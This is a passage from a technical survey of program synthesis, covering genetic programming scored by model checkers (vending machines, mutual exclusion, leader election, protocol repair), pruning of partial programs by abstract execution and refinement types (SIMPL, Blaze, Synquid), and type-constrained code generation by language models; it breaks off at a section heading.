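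Randomness in the search does not weaken the proof, because the proof concerns the finished program, not how the search found it. *What Can Automatic Programming Learn from Theoretical Computer Science?* (Johnson, 2002) surveyed other ways to combine randomized search with formal methods while keeping provable results, but few people took them up. *Hoare Logic-based Genetic Programming* (Pei, Lishan and colleagues, 2011), which Johnson co-wrote, still described almost all genetic programming systems as relying on testing alone for fitness. Its own system used a model checker and Hoare logic, which reasons about programs through preconditions and postconditions. Johnson's 2007 paper had already used a model checker as the entire fitness function.

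## A model checker as the fitness function: vending machines and mutual exclusion

Johnson's robot program makes one pass and stops, so a bound on its total movement is enough to judge its safety. A vending machine never stops, and whether it works depends on the order of events over time. Model checking suits such systems, and Johnson used it in a 2007 experiment to evolve vending machines.

### Always and eventually

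A model checker represents a system as a graph. Each node is a state, which records the value of every variable and where each process (a running program) is in its code. An arrow leads from one state to another if the system can move from the first to the second in one step. An execution is an endless path through the graph. There are usually infinitely many executions, but the checker can cover them all because the graph is finite. If an execution violates a property, the checker returns it as a counterexample.

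Temporal logic adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One property in Johnson's experiment contains the formula AG(coffee → AF(reset)). A stands for "on all paths", G for "always" and F for "eventually", so whenever the machine has served coffee, it must eventually reset. In *Model Checking-Based Genetic Programming with an Application to Mutual Exclusion*, Katz and Peled (2008) evolved programs for two processes that share a resource. One of their properties is □(p in Pre → ◇(p in CS)), where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". It requires that whenever process p asks to use the resource, p eventually gets it.

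Both are liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. Ordinary testing cannot refute them, because a machine that has not reset after a million steps might still reset on the next one. A safety property, such as "two processes never use the resource at once", fails at a definite step, so a test can refute it by reaching that step.

### Johnson's vending machines

Johnson evolved finite state machines, which are diagrams of labelled nodes joined by links. A second, fixed state machine represents the user. In the simpler task, specified by eight properties, the user inserts a coin, and the evolved machine must serve one coffee and reset. In the harder task, specified by 17 properties, the user inserts one coin for coffee or two for tea. A machine's fitness is the number of properties it satisfies.

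The search starts from a machine with a single node. In each generation it makes 20 mutated copies, checks every property on every copy, and keeps the copy that satisfies the most. Each mutation adds a link, adds a node with probability 0.4 and deletes a link with probability 0.3, so the machines grow gradually. Johnson started small because a large random machine has many routes through it, and a property such as "X must always be followed by Y" is likely to fail on one of them.

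On the simpler task, 25 of 30 runs satisfied all eight properties, after 6.5 generations on average, or about 130 candidates. The other five runs satisfied seven. On the harder task, none of the 30 runs satisfied all 17 properties. They satisfied 14 on average, and seven runs reached 16. Johnson apparently stopped these runs after 30 generations, or 600 candidates, while Katz and Peled's runs tested more than 150,000 programs on average. The failure on the harder task is therefore weak evidence against Johnson's method.

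### The flat landscape

If machines had been scored only on whether they met the whole specification, every machine in the harder task would have scored 0, and selection would have had no basis for preferring one over another. Researchers call this a flat fitness landscape. Counting properties gives 18 possible scores instead of two, but each property is still scored all or nothing. A machine that resets after coffee on most routes gets no more credit for that property than one that never resets.

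Johnson softened this by adding easier properties as stepping stones. In the simpler task, three of the eight properties require only that the machine can reach, respectively, a state with a coin inserted, a state that serves coffee and a reset state. A fourth requires that the machine *can* reset after coffee, while the full version requires that it *must*. Seven of the 17 properties in the harder task are stepping stones.

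The user has to invent the intermediate properties, and these can conflict with other properties. For example, the harder task forbids tea once the customer has chosen to insert one coin. A machine that never serves tea already meets this rule. Suppose a mutation makes tea possible, but not certain, after either choice. The machine now satisfies "tea is reachable" but breaks the ban on tea. If nothing else changes, it satisfies the same number of properties as before, although it is closer to a working machine.

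Johnson proposed several ways to smooth the fitness landscape further, such as estimating how many paths satisfy a property, perhaps with a probabilistic model checker. Katz and Peled tried probabilistic model checking, but it did not lead to solutions in their experiments. They had more success with a score based on how many bad choices it takes to violate a property.

### Two processes and one critical section

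Dijkstra described and solved the mutual exclusion problem in 1965. Two or more processes share something that only one may use at a time, such as a printer. Each process repeats four parts forever. It does not need the printer in the non-critical section, asks for it in the pre-protocol, uses it in the critical section, and gives it up in the post-protocol. Katz and Peled kept the two sections fixed and evolved the two protocols for two processes that run the same code. The processes communicate only through shared bits, written A[0], A[1] and, in some experiments, A[2]. In the code, `me` is the process's own number, 0 or 1, and `other` is the other process's number.

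Testing is unreliable here because a scheduler decides which process takes the next step. Two processes that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and an error may appear in only a few of them. The state graph is much smaller. With ten positions per process and three shared bits, there are at most 10 × 10 × 8 = 800 states.

The programs are typed trees, as in Montana's system. A mutation can replace or delete a subtree, insert a node above an existing one, or replace a node with one of its children. Katz and Peled hardly used crossover, because it may do more harm than good to such small and sensitive programs.

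Their specification consists of the following properties, which the checker examines level by level. Each property except mutual exclusion and deadlock freedom appears twice, once for each process.

| Level | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mutual exclusion | The two processes are never in the critical section together |
| 2 | Progress | A process in its post-protocol eventually returns to its non-critical section |
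| 3 | No contest | A process that asks while the other stays away eventually enters |
| 4 | Deadlock freedom | If both ask, at least one eventually enters |
| 4 | Starvation freedom, a stronger alternative to deadlock freedom | Every process that asks eventually enters |

If any property at one level is not fully satisfied, the checker stops, and all properties at higher levels score 0. Without this rule, a program could earn a high score while failing the basic requirement. For example, a program with empty protocols lets both processes enter the critical section without waiting. It satisfies five of the six properties in the deadlock-freedom version of the task and fails only mutual exclusion, which is the purpose of the program. Stopping early also saves the time of checking the remaining properties.

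### Four levels of satisfaction

Katz and Peled assumed a hostile scheduler that picks the order of steps to make the program fail. They graded each property by the number of choices such a scheduler would need.

| Level | Condition | Scheduler choices needed for a violation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No execution satisfies the property | None | 0 |
| 1 | The program can reach a state from which a violation is unavoidable | Finitely many | 70 |
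| 2 | A violation is possible but always avoidable | Infinitely many | 80 |
| 3 | Every execution satisfies the property | Impossible | 100 |

Suppose each process sets its own bit to 1 and then waits until the other's bit is 0. If the scheduler lets both processes set their bits before either checks the other's, both will wait forever. The scheduler needs only a few choices to cause this, so the program would score 70 on starvation freedom. A program would score 80 if a process could starve only when the scheduler always let it check the other's bit at the wrong moment. An ordinary model checker would reject both programs.

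To tell the levels apart, the checker divides the graph into strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another. Every endless execution eventually stays inside one component. A component that no arrow leaves is called a bottom component. The property scores 70 if some execution satisfies it but at least one bottom component contains no satisfying execution, since the program can become trapped there. It scores 80 if every bottom component contains a satisfying execution but some execution still violates the property.

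This analysis takes more computation than an ordinary check. A model checker first translates the property into an automaton, a machine that reads an execution and accepts or rejects it. Ordinary model checking can use an automaton that has several runs on the same execution, but Katz and Peled needed one with a single run on each execution, since otherwise a rejecting run would not show that the execution violates the property. In the worst case, the size of such an automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but this was manageable because the formulas were short.

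A program's fitness is its average score over all the properties, minus a deduction for size. The middle scores are high because Katz and Peled wanted two partly satisfied properties, together worth at least 140 points, to outweigh one fully satisfied property, worth 100. Programs can then improve on several properties at once.

### Runs in which nothing is asked

A process that never asks for the printer satisfies the property "whenever a process asks to enter, it eventually enters". This is called vacuous satisfaction, because the situation the property covers never arises. Katz and Peled's processes may stay in the non-critical section forever, so every program has executions of this kind. If the pre-protocol is an endless loop, no process that asks ever enters, but the executions in which nobody asks still satisfy the property. The program would then earn 70 points instead of 0.

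Katz and Peled removed the vacuous executions before the analysis by restricting the program's graph to executions in which the process asks at least once. If none remain, the program gets a preset level, usually 0. They also excluded unfair executions, in which the scheduler ignores one process forever. Adding "and the process eventually asks" to the property would have counted executions in which the process never asks as violations. Those executions are allowed, so even a correct program could not have reached 100.

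Johnson had addressed the same problem in the specification. The vending-machine property about resetting after coffee also requires that the machine can reach both the coffee state and the reset state, so a machine that never serves coffee does not satisfy it. The property that bans tea after one coin does not include a similar requirement.

### Deadlock, livelock and program size

Another gap in the analysis involved deadlock, in which neither process can take a step and the execution is stuck in a single state. Katz and Peled considered this slightly worse than other failures at level 1, so they deducted a little from the score when the bottom component contained only one state. A program could recover those points by adding lines that turned the deadlock into a livelock, in which the processes keep executing instructions but still make no progress. In the example of the two waiting processes,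 a useless assignment inside the waiting loop might be enough to raise the score.

This is a small case of specification hacking, which means satisfying a checker by exploiting a weakness in the specification or the score. Katz and Peled tolerated it because the extra lines made a mutation more likely to change the code around the deadlock and remove it. They report that this happened in one of their successful runs. It worked because these programs were only intermediate steps. The search accepts a program as a solution only if it fully satisfies every property, and a livelock violates at least one.

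Useless code also has a drawback, because programs in genetic programming tend to grow until they reach the size limit, which researchers call bloat. Katz and Peled subtracted 0.1 points from a program's score for every node in its tree. This penalty is small enough for longer programs to survive but large enough to favor the shorter of two otherwise equal programs. It also means no program can score exactly 100, so the search stops based on the model checker's result rather than the score.

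### What the runs found

Katz and Peled ran the search on three versions of the problem, each with a known solution. Every run began with 150 random programs. In each of up to 2,000 iterations, the system picked five programs at random, made 150 mutants from them, and chose five of these 155 to go back into the population, with probabilities proportional to fitness.

| Known solution | Shared bits | Conditions allowed | Requirement | Successful runs | Average run time | Average programs tested per run |
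|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit protocol | 2 | Simple | Deadlock freedom | 40% | 128 s | 156,600 |
| Dekker's algorithm | 3 | Simple | Starvation freedom | 6% | 397 s | 282,300 |
| Peterson's algorithm | 3 | With `and` and `or` | Starvation freedom | 7% | 363 s | 271,950 |

Generating and checking one program took about a millisecond on a 2.6 GHz processor. Repeating the search until it succeeded would take an average of about five minutes for the one-bit protocol, an hour and 50 minutes for Dekker's algorithm and just under an hour and a half for Peterson's.

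One run produced this program, which is similar to Dekker's algorithm:

```
Non Critical Section
A[me] = 1
While (A[other] == 1)
    While (A[2] == me)
        A[me] = 0
    A[me] = 1
Critical Section
A[2] = me
A[me] = 0
```

A process sets its own bit to 1 to show that it wants to enter. If the other's bit is 0, it enters. Otherwise, the process that last left the critical section, whose number is stored in A[2], gives way. It sets its bit back to 0 and waits in the inner loop, while the other keeps its bit at 1 and enters. When the other process leaves, it writes its own number into A[2], which releases the waiting process. Neither process can therefore enter repeatedly while the other waits.

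An earlier program in the same run had no `A[2] = me` line, and the condition of its inner loop was `A[0] != other`. For process 0, this condition is false once it has set its bit to 1, so it never gives way. For process 1, the condition is true while process 0's bit is 1, so process 1 always gives way. Process 1 can starve, but only if the scheduler always has it read `A[0]` while that bit is 1, so its starvation property gets 80. The other six properties get 100, and the average is 680 / 7 = 97.14. Subtracting 2.8 points for the tree's 28 nodes gives the score of 94.34 that Katz and Peled reported.

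The search then added `A[2] = me` to the post-protocol. Nothing read `A[2]` yet, so the line only added five nodes, which lowered the score to 93.84. A larger penalty might have eliminated the program at this point. A later mutation replaced the condition of the inner loop with `A[2] == me`, which raised the score for the last property to 100 and the overall score to 96.70. Graded scoring did not prevent the temporary drop, but it kept the drop small.

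On the one-bit problem, Katz and Peled let a search continue after it had found a correct program. The size penalty then reduced the program from 35 nodes to 29, and the shorter version was the known one-bit protocol. Some runs on the third problem found Peterson's algorithm, with 24 nodes. Another run found a 25-node solution that is shorter than Dekker's algorithm. Bar-David and Taubenfeld had already discovered this solution in 2003 by enumerating programs and checking each with a model checker.

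These rediscoveries show that the graded score can guide a search from random programs to algorithms that were once research results. But the problem was easier than the one Dijkstra faced, because Katz and Peled knew that a solution existed and gave the search the number of bits and the building blocks. They wrote that their search takes drastically less time on average than enumeration, but they did not run the two side by side. They also did not report success rates on the same problem for a score that only counts satisfied properties, so the experiments do not measure how much the four levels contributed.

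### Starting from a correct algorithm

The next step was to look for algorithms that nobody had published. *Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (Katz and Peled, 2008) starts the search from a correct algorithm that falls short on some practical requirement. For example, a process should wait only on its own variables, rather than repeatedly read one that belongs to the other process. The fitness function combines the temporal properties with such requirements. People had developed mutual exclusion algorithms in a similar way, by modifying existing ones.

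Katz and Peled also allowed a slight asymmetry between the processes by adding an operator, `not1`, that inverts a bit when process 1 uses it and does nothing when process 0 does. With it, the search found a variant of Peterson's algorithm. Peterson's waiting loop tests two conditions, whether the other process wants to enter and whose turn it is. The new loop, `While (A[other] != not1(turn))`, makes a single comparison between two bits. The correctness proof assumes that a process reads both bits in one indivisible step, as in the model, so it would not apply to a machine that reads them separately.

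In further runs, each process had two shared bits and one private bit. Katz and Peled first required that a process change only its own shared bits, and then that it wait only on its own bits. The search found an algorithm for each requirement, and the second was similar to one Kessels published in 1982. Katz and Peled described their algorithms as small improvements on existing ones.

### Programs for any number of processes

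All these algorithms work for exactly two processes. Most useful algorithms must work for any number of processes or any length of list, and Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a program is correct for every size. Katz and Peled (2009) addressed such a problem in *Synthesizing Solutions to the Leader Election Problem*. Processes in a ring each hold a different number, and each can send messages only to the next. They must find the process with the largest number without knowing how many processes there are.

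The model checker can still check a ring of a given size with given numbers. Katz and Peled checked each candidate on every ring up to a chosen size and graded it by whether none, some or all of the rings satisfied the property. The number of cases grows quickly with ring size. Eight processes can hold the numbers 1 to 8 in 5,040 orders around a ring, and each order needs its own check. To save time, the search checked only the better candidates on larger rings.

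Each check covers every execution of one ring, but the search checked only a sample of rings. Evolved programs therefore tended to work only for certain ring sizes, much as Castle's parity programs worked only on short lists. To counter this, Katz and Peled added checks on the structure of the programs.

Katz and Peled (2016), in *Synthesizing, correcting and improving code, using model checking-based genetic programming*, report that the search found several solutions, including the algorithm that Chang and Roberts published in 1979. In it, each process sends its number around the ring and passes on only numbers larger than its own, so only the largest returns to its sender. With n processes, the number of messages in the worst case grows with n². Better algorithms need a number proportional to n log n, which for a thousand processes is roughly ten thousand messages instead of a million.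 The search never found one of these. The properties describe only the result, so a program that sends unnecessary messages satisfies them as well as an efficient one.

### Finding and repairing an error

For larger protocols, checking every arrangement up to a given size is impractical. In *Code Mutation in Verification and Automatic Code Correction*, Katz and Peled used evolution to search for the arrangements too. They studied α-core, a published protocol in which coordinators set up joint actions among groups of processes. A process can offer to take part in several actions, and it withdraws its other offers once it commits to one. They suspected an error when they read the protocol's description, but they couldn't construct an example by hand.

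They represented an arrangement as a short program that creates processes and connects them to coordinators. They evolved these programs with the goal reversed, scoring an arrangement highly if the protocol failed on it. To guide the search toward failures, they gave an arrangement partial credit if an execution reached the place in the code where a condition had to hold, and full credit if the condition was false there.

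The search found an arrangement with two processes and two coordinators. Each coordinator counts its current offers. In the failing execution, one coordinator cancels an action and resets its count to 0. One process then makes a new offer, raising the count to 1. When an old refusal from the other process arrives, the coordinator subtracts 1. The count is now 0 although an offer is open, so the coordinator may wait forever for enough participants.

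The repair alternated between two searches. The first evolved a correction that worked on all the failing arrangements found so far, and the second looked for a new arrangement on which the corrected protocol failed. The initial correction worked only on the arrangement that had prompted it. After several rounds, the first search replaced the condition `n > 0`, which guarded the subtraction, with a test of whether the sender was still on the coordinator's list of open offers. The second search found no arrangement on which this version failed.

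The repaired protocol still has no proof. Katz and Peled also did part of the work themselves by writing the condition that the counter had to meet and allowing changes only in the code that handled refusals, which they had identified from the failing execution. Even so, the protocol had appeared at a conference and in a journal, and they knew of no earlier report of the error.

### Proofs for programs without loops

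Finite graphs are also awkward for programs that compute with large numbers. For evolved programs without loops, Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, replaced the model checker with an SMT solver, which decides whether a logical formula has a solution. The solver looks for an input that violates the postcondition and for one that satisfies it, so the score can separate programs that are wrong on every input, right on some inputs or right on all inputs. Each input on which a candidate failed became a test for later candidates. Running these tests is faster than calling the solver and makes the score finer.

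One task was to compute the average of two numbers, rounded down, without exceeding the largest number that fits in a variable. The search first tried adding the numbers and halving the sum, but the solver found two inputs whose sum overflowed. The next candidate halved each number before adding, which is wrong when both are odd. For 3 and 5 it gives 1 + 2 = 3, not 4. The final program computes `(X and Y) + ((X xor Y) >> 1)`, where `and` keeps the binary digits that both numbers share, `xor` keeps those that only one has, and `>> 1` halves. The shared digits count once in the average and the others count half, so the result is right and nothing overflows. The solver proved the program correct for every input of the chosen width.

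### Where the method stops

The size of the graph limits what a model checker can score. If each process has ten positions in its code and its own shared bit, two processes have at most 400 states, five have 3.2 million, and ten have about 10 trillion. Katz and Peled considered their method best suited to small but intricate problems, with code of tens of lines up to a couple of hundred. A check that takes a millisecond for two processes is quick enough to repeat 280,000 times, but one that takes a minute would need more than six months for the same run.

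The score is also only an estimate of how close a program is to being correct. Katz and Peled (2010) described the main challenge for their tool, MCGP, as constructing a score that correlates well with this distance. Katz and Peled (2016) acknowledge that the ranking does not measure how many mutations a program still needs. If a search stalls, the user can adjust the fitness function by changing the weights of the properties or adding new ones, so the method is only partly automatic.

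A failed search is also weak evidence that no solution exists. Enumeration up to a given size eventually finds a correct program or shows that none exists up to that size, but a random search never exhausts its search space. With a success rate of 6%, as for Dekker's algorithm, ten runs in a row would all fail 54% of the time even though a solution exists. It would take 49 failed runs to bring that probability below 5%, and for a new problem nobody knows the success rate in advance.

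Finally, the mutations don't depend on why a program failed. The model checker can produce the exact execution that violates a property, but the search uses only the score, which affects which programs are mutated but not where. Katz and Peled suggested analyzing the cause of each violation and directing mutations at the part of the program tree responsible for it.

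## Discarding partial programs: refinement types and abstract execution

Katz and Peled's search finishes each program before the model checker examines it, so each rejection removes only one program. A top-down search can also check partial programs with holes, and rejecting one removes every program the search would have built by filling its holes.

### Running a program that has holes

Top-down enumeration starts from a single hole, written `?`, and keeps a list of partial programs. At each step it takes the smallest partial program and makes a copy for each way of filling a hole with a constant, a variable or an operation with holes of its own. When a program has no holes left, the search runs it on the examples.

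Suppose expressions consist of x, 1, 2, addition and multiplication, and the program must return 8 for x = 3. The search has reached `x * (x + ?)`. There are 885 ways to fill the hole `?` with up to two levels of operations, and about 1.57 million with up to three. Enumeration would build and run all of them.

Abstract execution applies interval analysis to the partial program once, giving the hole a range that covers every value a filling could produce. Here x is 3, and sums and products of positive integers are also positive integers, so the hole's range is [1, +∞].

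| Partial program | Range for x = 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `x * (x + ?)` | [12, +∞] | Discard, because 8 lies outside |
| `x + ?` | [4, +∞] | Keep |
| `x + (x + ?)` | [7, +∞] | Keep |
| `x * ?` | [3, +∞] | Keep |

Filling the hole in `x + (x + ?)` with 2 gives 3 + (3 + 2) = 8, which solves the problem. In the last row, every completion of `x * ?` is wrong because no whole number times 3 is 8. The analysis keeps it anyway, since a range can't express "multiple of 3". This slows the search but doesn't lose a solution.

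### Loops with missing statements

So and Oh (2017), in *Synthesizing Imperative Programs from Examples Guided by Static Analysis*, applied this method to small programs with loops, conditionals and arrays. The user of their tool, SIMPL, supplies a few examples, the constants and variables that the program may use, and an outline. For reversing the digits of a number, the examples are 1 → 1, 12 → 21 and 123 → 321, and the outline is:

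```
reverse(n) { r := 0; while (?) { ? }; return r; }
```

In 2.5 seconds, SIMPL filled the condition with `n > 0` and the body with four statements that move the last digit of n to the end of r.

SIMPL runs each partial program abstractly on the input of each example. During such a search it might reach this program, which it can discard using the example 1 → 1:

```
r := 0;
while (n > 0) {
    r := n + 1;
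    n := ?;
}
return r;
```

Since n starts at 1, the loop runs at least once and sets r to 2. The hole can then give n any value, but the loop repeats only if n is positive, so r is again at least 2. The result lies in [2, +∞], which excludes 1. An analysis for all inputs, like the one behind Johnson's fitness bonus, would have to include the case where the loop never runs and r stays 0. Its range would then contain 1, and the partial program would not be discarded.

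A second analysis records formulas instead of ranges. If a hole sets x and the last assignment to r is `r := x * 10`, the analysis represents x by an unknown β and r by 10β. If r must equal 1, the equation 10β = 1 has no whole-number solution, so SIMPL discards the program. In the expression language above, the same analysis would turn `x * ?` into 3β = 8 and discard every program of that form, which the range analysis kept.

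So and Oh tested SIMPL on 30 introductory problems from online forums, with two to four examples each. The baseline was the same search without the analysis. It still simplified programs to avoid repeated work, for example by replacing `r := x * 0` with `r := 0`.

| Problem | Without the analysis | With the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each digit occurs | 1,094.1 s | 0.2 s |
| Reverse an integer | 367.3 s | 2.5 s |
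| Cube each element of an array | 716.1 s | 13.0 s |
| Add up 1 + (1 + 2) + … + (1 + … + n) | 324.9 s | 37.6 s |
| Add up absolute values | 50.5 s | 12.1 s |
| Average of all 30 problems | 165.5 s | 6.6 s |

The average speed-up is 25-fold, but it comes from the hard problems, since the baseline solved 11 of the 30 in under a second. The outlines also greatly reduce how much SIMPL has to synthesize. In 27 of the problems, it had to complete a single loop, and the user had already written the code around it. So and Oh checked all 30 solutions by hand and found no errors.

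### Why a discard has to be safe

A false alarm during enumeration removes all completions of a partial program, whereas in Johnson's system it only reduced a safe program's bonus. The range for a hole may therefore be too wide but never too narrow. Suppose the designer of the expression language forgot the constant 1 and gave the hole the range [2, +∞]. The partial program `(x + ?) * 2` would then have the range [10, +∞], and the search would discard it along with `(x + 1) * 2`, which correctly returns 8.

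So and Oh give a theorem that SIMPL discards a partial program only if none of its completions is a solution. SIMPL therefore finds a solution whenever the baseline would. The printed rules don't quite support this, because they create one unknown per variable instead of one per hole. Consider this partial program:

```
x := ?;
r := x;
x := ?;
r := r - x;
return r;
```

Both holes receive the same unknown, so r becomes β − β. If the answer should be 1, the rules discard the program because β − β = 1 has no solution, although filling the holes with 1 and 0 gives the right answer. Creating a new unknown for each hole would fix this. SIMPL still solved every problem in the experiment, but the flaw shows that an analysis can easily lose solutions without any sign of an error.

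The guarantee is also limited to programs the baseline can reach. To avoid infinite loops, SIMPL allows a loop variable to change only in the last statement of the loop, which excludes some loops that would terminate.

### Adding precision only where it is needed

A more precise analysis discards more programs, but each check takes longer. *Presynthesis* (2026) addresses this by modelling the operations of the language before any particular problem is posed. Blaze, the system in Wang, Dillig and Singh's *Program Synthesis using Abstraction Refinement* (2017), instead starts with a very coarse analysis and refines it whenever a wrong program gets through.

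In their example, a program starts from x and repeatedly adds or multiplies by 2 or 3, and the goal is to find one that returns 9 for the input 1. The analysis may use facts such as "between 1 and 8", "between 1 and 4" or an exact value. At first it uses none of them for computed values, so it treats every program as one that might return 9.

| Round | Program tried | Actual result | Fact added to the analysis |
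|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x` | 1 | Between 1 and 8 |
| 2 | `x + 2` | 3 | Between 1 and 4 |
| 3 | `x * 3` | 3 | Exactly 1 |
| 4 | `(x + 2) * 3` | 9 | None, because this is the solution |

After each failure, Blaze proves that the program cannot return 9 and adds the facts in the proof to the analysis. It looks for the most general facts that suffice, because these exclude more programs. In the second round, it recorded that x is between 1 and 4 rather than exactly 1, which is enough to show that `x + 2` is at most 8. The same fact excludes `x + 3` and `x * 2`, so Blaze never runs them. In all, it runs four of the 21 programs that have at most two operations.

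Blaze builds expressions from small pieces instead of filling holes from the top down. It groups expressions with the same abstract value, which extends the pruning by observational equivalence that Peleg's slides describe. That pruning keeps expressions that return 3 and 4 separate, but Blaze can treat both as "between 1 and 4" and discard them together. Each operation's abstract version covers all its real results, so Blaze never discards a correct program and finds a solution if one exists within the size limit.

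Wang and colleagues tested Blaze on 108 string problems from a synthesis competition and 39 matrix problems from programming forums. They compared it with a version that uses exact values throughout and with bottom-up enumeration that merges equivalent programs.

| | String problems | Matrix problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by Blaze | 90 of 108 | 39 of 39 |
| Average time for Blaze | 0.49 s | 3.35 s |
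| Speed-up over exact values | 363-fold | 262-fold |
| Speed-up over enumeration | 16-fold | 115-fold |

On strings, the speed-ups cover only problems that both methods solved. The version with exact values solved 56 and enumeration solved 54, so the figures leave out the problems these methods failed to solve. The analysis hardly mattered on easy problems, since Blaze was only 1.5 times as fast as enumeration on the 40 string problems that enumeration solved in under a second. Most of the 18 string problems that Blaze failed had no solution in its language.

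However, an expert must choose the possible facts for each new domain and specify how every operation affects them. For example, reshaping a matrix keeps the number of elements the same. The search for good facts can also be slow. One matrix problem with 640 entries took 53 seconds because Blaze had more than 100,000 combinations of facts to consider.

### Types that carry a condition

These analyses compare partial programs with examples, so the finished program is only known to work on those examples. A refinement type can describe the result for every input. It is an ordinary type with a logical condition attached, such as {Int | ν ≥ 0}, the type of integers that are at least 0, where ν stands for the value. The condition may also include the function's arguments.

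Polikarpova, Kuraj and Solar-Lezama (2015), in *Program Synthesis from Polymorphic Refinement Types*, built a system called Synquid that takes such a type as its specification. For example, the function `replicate` should return a list of n copies of x. Its type, with Nat for the integers that are at least 0, is:

```
replicate :: n: Nat → x: α → {List α | len ν = n}
```

The type variable α stands for any type, as in Montana's generic functions. Synquid also receives the types of the building blocks. The empty list `Nil` has length 0, and `Cons`, which puts an element in front of a list, returns a list one element longer. `dec` subtracts 1 and `inc` adds 1.

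Synquid first tries `Nil`. Its length is 0, which equals n only if n is 0. Synquid keeps the candidate, works out the weakest condition under which it is correct, n ≤ 0, and makes that the test of an `if`. With this technique, called condition abduction, Synquid doesn't have to guess tests blindly. The other branch has to handle n > 0.

In that branch, consider the partial program `Cons ? ?`. The whole list must have length n and `Cons` adds 1, so the list in the second hole must have length n − 1. The first hole needs a value of type α, and x is the only one available. `Nil` has the wrong length for the second hole unless n is 1. A recursive call, `replicate ? x`, returns a list as long as its first argument says, so that argument must equal n − 1. The candidates n and `inc n` would make the list too long, while `dec n` fits:

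```
replicate n x = if n ≤ 0 then Nil
                else Cons x (replicate (dec n) x)
```

Synquid rejects n and `inc n` before it checks the length, because it requires the first argument of a recursive call to be at least 0 and smaller than n. Without this rule, the simplest answer would be `replicate n x = replicate n x`, which calls itself forever. This program also satisfies its specification vacuously, since it never returns and so never produces a list of the wrong length.

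For most functions, a condition on the result doesn't determine a single condition on each argument. If `f x` must be at least 0, for example, f might subtract 1 from a positive x or add 1 to an x that is at least −1. Synquid therefore passes down a weaker condition that every correct argument must meet, and checks the rest after filling in more of the program. Suppose the goal is a list of length 5 and the search has reached `append xs ?`, where `xs` has length 6. The second list would need a length of −1, which is impossible, so Synquid rejects the partial program without trying any second list. The reasoning is the same as for `x * (x + ?)`, with lengths in place of values.

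### What the early checks contributed

Polikarpova and colleagues tested Synquid on 64 problems, including five sorting algorithms and operations on balanced search trees. It solved all of them, all but seven in less than 5 seconds. These runs used search limits tuned to each problem. When all problems in a category shared the same limits, three failed to finish within two minutes.

The best evidence for pruning comes from running Synquid with parts of it switched off. Synquid ran out of time or memory on 33 of the 64 problems when its checks on partly built function calls were disabled. It failed on 37 when a simple search replaced its fast method for finding conditions. For example, when a program inserts a key into the right-hand subtree below a search tree node with key y, the new key must be greater than y. The checks let Synquid reject y as the key to insert before it considers which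 tree to insert into. Disabling them raised the time for this problem from under two seconds to over two minutes.

The success rate is weaker evidence of the range of programs that Synquid can handle, because Polikarpova and colleagues chose problems that its types could express. They wanted the three hardest problems from each of several earlier systems, but for λ² they had to go through the ten hardest to find three that they could specify. They could not specify, for example, functions that collect the tree nodes satisfying a given test.

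### The work left to the user

Synquid proves that a program has the requested type, so it can return a wrong program if that type is too weak. If the type of `replicate` required only a list, `Nil` would satisfy it for every n. If it required a list of n integers and x were an integer, a list of n zeros would satisfy it. The type variable α rules this out because the function can get values of type α only from x.

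A type that looks strong can still allow incorrect programs. The paper's type for sorting requires an increasing list with the same set of elements as the input. A set doesn't record how often an element occurs, so a function that turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] satisfies the type. Synquid happened to produce an ordinary insertion sort.

Stronger types also speed up the search, because they let Synquid derive stricter requirements for each hole. When its only building block for sorting was `foldr`, which combines the elements of a list one by one, Synquid derived from the type of the whole program that the missing function must insert an element into a sorted list. It then wrote that function separately. Usually the user has to supply such intermediate types. For merge sort, these describe how to split a list and how to merge two sorted lists, which is most of the idea behind the algorithm.

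Writing a type can still take less effort than writing examples. For insertion into a search tree, the Myth system needed 20 examples, each with two whole trees, while the type specifies only that the result contains the old keys and the new one. Examples are easier to write when the exact shape of the result matters.

### Why evolution gains less

In enumeration, every completion of `x * (x + ?)` descends from that one partial program, so deleting it removes them all. An evolving population consists of finished programs, which don't share such an ancestor. If the system rejects `x * (x + 1)`, crossover can still produce `x * (x + 2)` from two other parents. The system could check each new program for contexts that no completion can make correct, but it would have to run the analysis on every child, and each rejection would rule out only one program.

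Genetic programming also needs incorrect programs as steps toward correct ones. Enumeration can discard `x * (x + 1)` because it returns 12 for x = 3 instead of the required 8. In genetic programming, one mutation turns it into `x + (x + 1)`, which returns 7, and a second turns that into `x + (x + 2)`, which returns 8. Discarding every program of the form `x * (x + ?)` would block this path to the solution, even though none of the discarded programs is correct. Pruning is safe when no completion of a partial program can be correct, but mutation can also change the parts that the partial program treats as fixed.

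Enumeration can't use partial success in this way. Unlike genetic search, it is guaranteed to find a solution, but the guarantee is useful only if the search reaches the right program size in time. Synquid has a similar guarantee, but only up to a chosen depth of function calls and pattern matches.

### Language models that choose what goes into a hole

A sound analysis rules out hopeless partial programs but doesn't rank the rest. The systems above simply try small programs first. *Narcissus* uses a language model's proposals to order an enumerative search, while keeping every rule of the grammar available. The model may put `x * ?` ahead of `x + ?` because 8 looks like a product, and a sound analysis can then discard `x * ?`. But the model's ranking is only a guess. If the model ranks the correct program low, the search should only postpone that program, because discarding it would give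 up the guarantee.

Other recent systems let the model write the program itself and use types to limit its choices. In *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025), a language model generates a program together with the proof that it is well typed. One filter rejects tokens of the wrong kind, such as a variable where a function definition needs a type. Another checks the conditions of each typing rule as the model applies it. If the model uses f as an integer after declaring it a boolean, the proof cannot continue, so the system abandons that branch. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) has the model fill typed holes in templates, while a mask on the model's vocabulary blocks names that don't exist.

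Refinement types would let such systems reject more partial programs, though checking these types requires solving logical formulas. Ordinary types are easier to check after every token, but a model constrained only by them could still write a `replicate` that returns an empty list.

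## Type checking while a language model writes TypeScript

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which language models wrote TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. About 94% of the compile errors were type errors, and the other 6% were syntax errors such as a missing bracket. The paper's system therefore checks types while the model is writing, and blocks any token after which no well-typed program is possible.

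### Why a compiler cannot judge half a program

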